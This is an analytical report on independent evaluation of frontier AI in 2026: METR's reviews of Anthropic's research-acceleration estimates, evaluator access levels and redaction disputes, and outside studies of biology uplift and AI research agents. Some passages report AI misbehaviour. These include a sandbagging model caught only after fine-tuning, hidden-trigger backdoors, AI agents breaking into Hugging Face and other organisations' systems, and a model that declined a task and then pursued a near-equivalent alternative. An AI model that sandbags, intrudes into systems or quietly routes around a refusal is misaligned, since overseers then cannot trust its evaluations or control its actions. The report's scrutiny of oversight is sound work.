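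His argument is strong for a training method that competitors could copy, but weaker for results that reveal little about how the company achieved them. OpenAI has published some results of that kind, including a training trend and success rates for its internal agents. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and thezvi wants the US Congress to demand the full report.

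Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other experts try. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear whether the company has done so.

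### METR's reviews of two risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of the risks from its models, and METR has twice reviewed the part on automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

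METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A sample of 16 is so small that even if everyone in it had given the same answer, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed, by the same calculation as for a run of failed attempts. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research without fully automating it.

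If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. This evidence came largely from testing and using the model, which does not require internal records.

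That kind of evidence was running out by Anthropic's next report, which came out in August and covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less sure, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. The company now had to estimate the acceleration more directly, from data that outsiders lacked.

Anthropic set a warning threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development before it reaches that threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly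 already crossed the threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

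The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2 in practice. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that seems right. The public wording was defensible as a report of Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty readers needed to judge how close the company was to its own threshold.

By October the central estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, and METR's broader judgement was "about twice". Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of its report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Whether it had depends partly on whether the threshold applies to the total speed-up or only to AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The total would then be just short of two, and AI's contribution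 somewhat further below it, but METR's range allows either figure to be above two.

### Two weeks later, with public models only

On 20 November METR published a second report, this time on models that anyone can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The rest of the title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

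The new report adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to those METR had used to estimate time horizons, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. For the longest tasks, METR could only estimate how long people would need. If it overestimated all of them by the same factor, every horizon in that range would be too long but the growth rate would be right. If its errors grew with task length, the growth rate would be wrong too.

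Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. In one task they had to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. Developers can more easily use reinforcement learning to improve a model's code than its choice of research questions, because that choice is much harder to score.

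Like any failures, these show only a lower bound on what the models can do. A better scaffold or more training might have produced a useful evaluation, and the three unreleased Claude models might have done better even without that help. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative tests were a welcome change and that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. He also thought much more work was needed.

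| | 5 November report | 20 November report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | Public models |
| Main evidence | Internal scores, training data, interviews | METR's own tests |
| Main result | Progress about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI | Rapid growth on checkable tasks, weaker judgement |
| What it could not show alone | Whether models had become as good at open-ended research | How fast a company's internal models improve, and why |
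| Who could check it | Nobody without Anthropic's data | In principle, anyone with access to the models and similar tasks |

The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly as an assistant and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Models with poor judgement can still save people a great deal of time if the people supply the judgement. The second report is also a reason to be careful with the first, because AECI mostly measures checkable tasks and may overstate progress on everything else. METR also saw reasons AECI might understate progress, including signs that it had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

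### Shorter horizons on real work

In an essay published on the same day as METR's second report, the writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is. He compared forecasts based on benchmark scores with figures from Google and OpenAI on how their own staff use AI. He relied on a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

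The companies' data implied much shorter horizons than the benchmarks did. Naam calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He thinks developers and forecasters now have enough real data to stop relying on such extrapolations.

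Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer would need. An expert in the particular field, as OpenAI's researchers are in their own work, might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gaps to about four at Google and three at OpenAI, which are still large. Task selection may also matter. If researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

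Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI emphasised faster progress on longer tasks. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Both claims can be true. As a rough check, we can place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and assume that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. OpenAI's four figures then give these horizons:

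| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the four months in METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. However, the 80% figures extrapolate from only two groups of tasks to lengths well outside both. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been about 28 minutes. These four numbers aren't enough to support Naam's conclusion about slow growth, which needs the full data for short tasks.

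The kind of work mattered as much as its length, so a single time horizon for "AI research" averages over large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. From August to October, the rate was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

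Naam's evidence gives good reason to doubt forecasts in which AI soon does months of research unaided. It is much weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. An agent that can reliably work alone for only 16 minutes may still save a researcher hours a day, if the researcher checks its work and it runs cheaply in many copies. If AI mostly assists Anthropic's staff, as METR found, we would expect research to speed up even though agents can work alone only for short periods. The data also come from different companies, and Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, outsiders can't test whether its agents are more reliable than OpenAI's or whether its researchers get more out of unreliable ones.

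## Access agreements: what evaluators see, for how long, and what they may publish

METR could study Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed. Outside evaluators mostly get access to unreleased models and company records through such agreements, which also set how long the evaluators have and what they may publish. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. By autumn there was a public dispute over the terms of evaluators' access.

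### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that descriptions of access often mix up: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about it, and how many days the evaluator has. An evaluator might receive a model with no safeguards but learn nothing about its training data, or get hundreds of pages of documents and four days to read them. The researchers combine the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

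| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; classifiers on or off | System prompt, tools, topics covered in training, how the safeguards work, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Obvious dangers, and whether a failure was really a refusal |
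| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, sampling controls, classifier responses | Also tool configurations, and a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Skills that only training brings out, and weak points in the safeguards |
| AL3 | Also activations and gradients, training with the evaluator's own objective, direct access to the classifiers | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Internal signs of sandbagging, and whether the company's own results hold up |

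In the auditing game for sandbagging, the blue team caught Cedar only after the team could train the model, so it would have needed AL2. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 now, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the added risk. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

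More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. An evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples and therefore less time. But if a model misbehaves only when its input contains a hidden trigger, queries will probably miss the trigger, even if the evaluator has read many documents.

The levels describe the testing of a single model and don't include interviews with staff. They also don't cover publication, so an evaluator with AL3 access could still be unable to tell anyone what it found.

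### How many days evaluators have had

AL1 is meant as a minimum, but few evaluators have had 20 business days. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the launch, according to miclchen, who compiled the dates from public documents with the help of an AI model. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and had three working days for Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave METR seven days with GPT-4.5 and SecureBio eight with GPT-5.5. METR had longer with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release and evaluated for three weeks. For many other tests nobody has published a duration, so these cases may not be typical.

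Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. More computing power doesn't fully solve this, because a single attempt can take a long time. GPT-6 Astra, for example, typically needed nearly two days to break into AISI's Zero Energy network. Evaluators can run many attempts at once, but if they wait for the results before improving the scaffold, they will get through only three rounds in a week.

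Information can also arrive late. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A two-day review would have missed those transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's.

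Longer tests can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the results may describe a version that nobody will use. One way to avoid these problems is to assess the company at regular intervals, regardless of what it is about to release.

### From private pilots to contestable redactions

METR first worked under much weaker terms. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, and that nobody should consider it an audit.

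METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that was not tied to a model's release date. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. All four companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it.

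The companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they had approved any of their information for publication. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after seeing a bad private report, the public report would still have covered four companies, and no reader would have known. There is no sign that this happened, but the public can't rule it out. METR offered the option to get companies to take part in something new, and it may have been necessary, but it would be much harder to justify in an established system.

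From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test how well it monitored its AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Reuters reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

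In October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported that six METR staff had this access, with company hardware and office space. They could use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. SecureBio started at the first tier, where it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

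| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | An early version of the model | A week at most | — |
| METR, pilot with four companies (February–March 2026) | The best internal models, raw reasoning, information about internal use | One month | Companies could withhold their own information or leave silently, but not approve the report |
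| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The final model and a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | Before release | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring (July–August 2026) | Internal code, documentation, some staff | Three weeks | Broad summary only, with redactions the evaluators could not independently disclose |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | The unreleased model | Before release | Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text |
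| SecureBio, Anthropic's first tier (October 2026) | Material for one chapter of a risk report | — | Anthropic must approve |
| METR, Anthropic's third tier (October 2026) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | — | Anthropic can't veto findings, and METR can publicly question redactions |

Evaluators' access has grown faster than their freedom to publish. The spring pilot let METR publish without approval, but three months later METR again needed OpenAI's consent to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as it disclosed at the top of its summary (METR, 2026).

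### When the developer chooses, pays or edits

An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access again. METR has said that this risk affected its spring pilot, in which it objected only to fairly important redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

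METR stood by its conclusions both times. The pressure probably affects tone and emphasis more than conclusions, but readers can't check this. A developer's choice of evaluator also determines which questions the evaluation covers, because a group that specialises in biology won't find a weakness in network monitoring.

Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. METR takes no money for its assessments, and it doesn't need developers' fees. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. But it does accept free use of models, which can be worth a lot. In March 2026, someone stole a METR access key and used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free.

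Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside the company. Anthropic will pay for this work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An open letter from evaluators says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture hardly meets that condition, and an unfavorable report could cost it much more than the evaluation contract.

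Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Evaluators funded by donors can avoid taking developers' money, but they then depend on the donors.

The effect of redactions depends largely on whether the evaluator may mention them. Suppose an evaluator runs five tests, one goes badly, and the developer removes that result as confidential. If the evaluator can't mention the removal, the public sees only four reassuring results. If it can say that it omitted a fifth result that weakens the conclusion, readers know not to rely on the other four, even without learning what happened in the fifth.

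METR has sometimes gone further and judged the redactions. Anthropic let it read the unredacted version of a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for them. This gives readers a second opinion on material they can't see, though from an organisation that Anthropic chose.

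### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

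The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account left out some of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are better than those it offered METR and Redwood in the summer.

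Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses, but most of what an evaluator learns may be confidential, including the evidence that a model is dangerous. The clause can therefore give the developer almost a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

More than 200 researchers signed the evaluators' open letter, which also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including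 access to the training code. Anthropic announced its tiers the next day. The third tier meets much of this but excludes model architecture.

A right to contest redactions is valuable, but it doesn't restore the redacted evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report, whereas its new terms allow only "narrowly defined" redactions. How much this improves on the old terms will depend on who decides what counts as narrow.

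### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Training methods cost a great deal to develop but are easy to describe, so a competitor could learn something valuable from one conversation. An evaluator who works with several companies may pass it on unintentionally. Leaks could also make AI more dangerous if they help less careful companies catch up or push everyone to move faster. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in METR's November report.

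Access to the model itself carries other risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a real cyberattack. Someone with white-box access might work out parts of a model's design or even some of its weights. Leaked details of how an evaluator got past the safeguards would help attackers, and even an honest evaluator may be easier to steal from than the developer.

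METR (2026) has published evidence for this last concern. In March 2026, a fault in an app that one of its researchers had built with AI help exposed a key for public models, and a thief used the key for three weeks. METR didn't notice at first because its own experiments use so many tokens and nobody was paying for the ones the thief used. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their login details, possibly to gain access to frontier models.

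At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only results from public models but also contained some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR took the service offline. The attackers had tried the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any non-public data.

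METR considers both incidents near-misses. They show that evaluators have become targets because of the access they hold, and that a small nonprofit can make serious mistakes. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones. It already restricted each researcher to transcripts from the models that person was authorised to use, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes. The May incident put sensitive model output at risk but did not expose any model's weights, and METR doesn't need a copy of the weights for tests through a programming interface.

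Access also takes up staff time. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter in the forum thread *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explained that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep a model running for outsiders, and that the contacts on both sides kept changing. The commenter proposed that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to as well. This rule would make access routine, without a new negotiation each time, but the company would still have to support the evaluators.

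### Access without giving everything away

Most of these problems have partial solutions. A developer can let evaluators fine-tune a model or read its activations through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. It can also set evaluators' accounts to expire automatically, record what they open, and show them only what they need. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors in other industries already work under similar restrictions. They also discuss secure enclaves, computing environments where each side can keep its data private, but these are still cumbersome for very large models.

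Evaluators can work with documents and code on the company's premises. METR and Redwood did so at OpenAI, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. This arrangement would have prevented a leak like the one METR nearly had in May, because the evaluators took no devices home.

But on-site work makes confidential interviews harder. Reuters reported that the companies were considering having staff watch embedded teams, and an employee who thinks a test was badly run may not say so in front of a colleague. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

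The developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks between companies. This is reasonable for individuals. If the rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. The few capable evaluators would each be limited to one company at a time, so none could compare the companies from the inside.

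Secrets are hardest to handle when they are also the evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model's reasoning unreadable, the public can't judge the risk without learning something about the method. The best option is probably to let the evaluator see everything relevant, publish its conclusion and say how much the conclusion depends on what it had to leave out. The public then has to trust the evaluator, which is reasonable only if the evaluator can do without the developer's goodwill.

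### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge and give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: the AI evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provide others.

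| Assessor | Task | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with six people | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk in substance to staff it has not pre-approved |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
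| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training | — | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics quickly said this was not employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate. The three dismissed employees also saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's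 promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the promise, because an employee would not have ordinary access if colleagues needed permission to discuss work with them.

Apollo's terms contain one advance. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for interviews. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This stops rumours from appearing as findings, but also lets OpenAI keep a true account out of the report when no document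 supports it.

All four projects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would catch misbehaviour. None is mainly about how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a network, although METR may run elicitation experiments. To answer those questions, outsiders still rely mostly on short tests before release. thezvi points out that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

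### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal standard for evaluators' access, though it applies only to companies that sign it. It requires "appropriate" access, information and time, and says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary AEF-1 standard also says that evaluators of substantially new systems often need 20 business days. AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6.

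The Code doesn't define appropriate access. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They argue that even the minimum access should include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its raw chain of thought, because the Code already requires this for outside evaluators who monitor a model after release. That seems sensible, but they accept that others may read the Code differently. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

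Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to investigate systemic risks or when a company's information is not enough to check compliance. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't provide this access. Unlike METR or Apollo, the Commission can therefore insist on seeing a model, and the developer doesn't choose the experts. Independent researchers gain a right of access only if the Commission appoints them.

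American rules depend much more on the developers' cooperation. In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out. OpenAI presented its four assessors partly as a way of meeting the accord. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

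California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court could order OpenAI to hand over records that no evaluator can demand, though the court might keep them from the public.

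## What independent researchers have found from outside

Most researchers who study AI have no agreement with a developer. They test models that anyone can pay for or download, and they can publish without asking the company. They also set their own timetables, so they can take on projects that an invited evaluator with two weeks can't. These have included an eight-week laboratory trial and an attempt to have AI agents write papers for a leading conference.

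### Virology scores above the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. It covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Justen (*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, 2025) ran 27 released models ten times each on eight biology tests, including the text-only part of the VCT. Between November 2022 and April 2025, the best score on that part more than quadrupled, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

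The most informative later scores come from testers with privileged access. SecureBio had a week in April 2026 to test pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. The newer version scored 52.0% on the full VCT, higher than any expert's score, though experts often answered only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 refused no questions, so if an ordinary customer's attempt at the same test failed, the filter would be the first thing to suspect.

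SecureBio also found that, in tests with biological design software, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then worked on a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original criteria. Testers would have missed this if they had scored every refusal as zero or counted every refusal as a success for the safeguards.

### A laboratory trial of novices

A model with a high VCT score can answer questions written by experts, but someone without training may not know what to ask it or be able to carry out its advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

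The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

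The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help novices who faced fewer safeguards than ordinary customers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is very imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

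Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

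The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. The results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

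The gap between the test scores and the laboratory results is still striking, because the researchers picked these models partly for their VCT scores. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample.

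The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture, which suggests that more of the same kind of use wouldn't have helped much, though more skilled use might have. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

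The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of two funders of the trial with a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main comparison in advance, so the funding is a minor concern.

### Agents with unpublished research questions

Outsiders have had similar difficulty testing whether AI can do AI research. A task with an automatic score is easy to repeat, but it doesn't test the choice of what to study. Some developers of research agents have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

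Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried another approach, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. They gave these questions to AI agents, which could not look up the findings. Researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

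Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model that ordinary customers could use. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full use of a computer and the web. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The two agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped all its original ideas within 14 hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction.

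Two rejections are a small sample, consistent with a true success rate as high as 78% by the same calculation used for failed hacking attempts. The papers' low marks are more informative than the number of rejections, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

A better scaffold might have helped, since a software bug wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, to check whether the set-up was to blame. Sol used better data but failed in much the same way, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models because they had no access to Mythos 5 and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do AI research.

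The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. To limit the effect of such views, they recorded 12 collaborators' predictions beforehand. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering, as nine of 11 expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

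METR also found weak judgement when it tested public models in November, so the pattern doesn't depend on one team's choice of papers. The pattern doesn't show how much AI can speed up a company's research when people make the decisions.

### A discovery made by training GPT-4o

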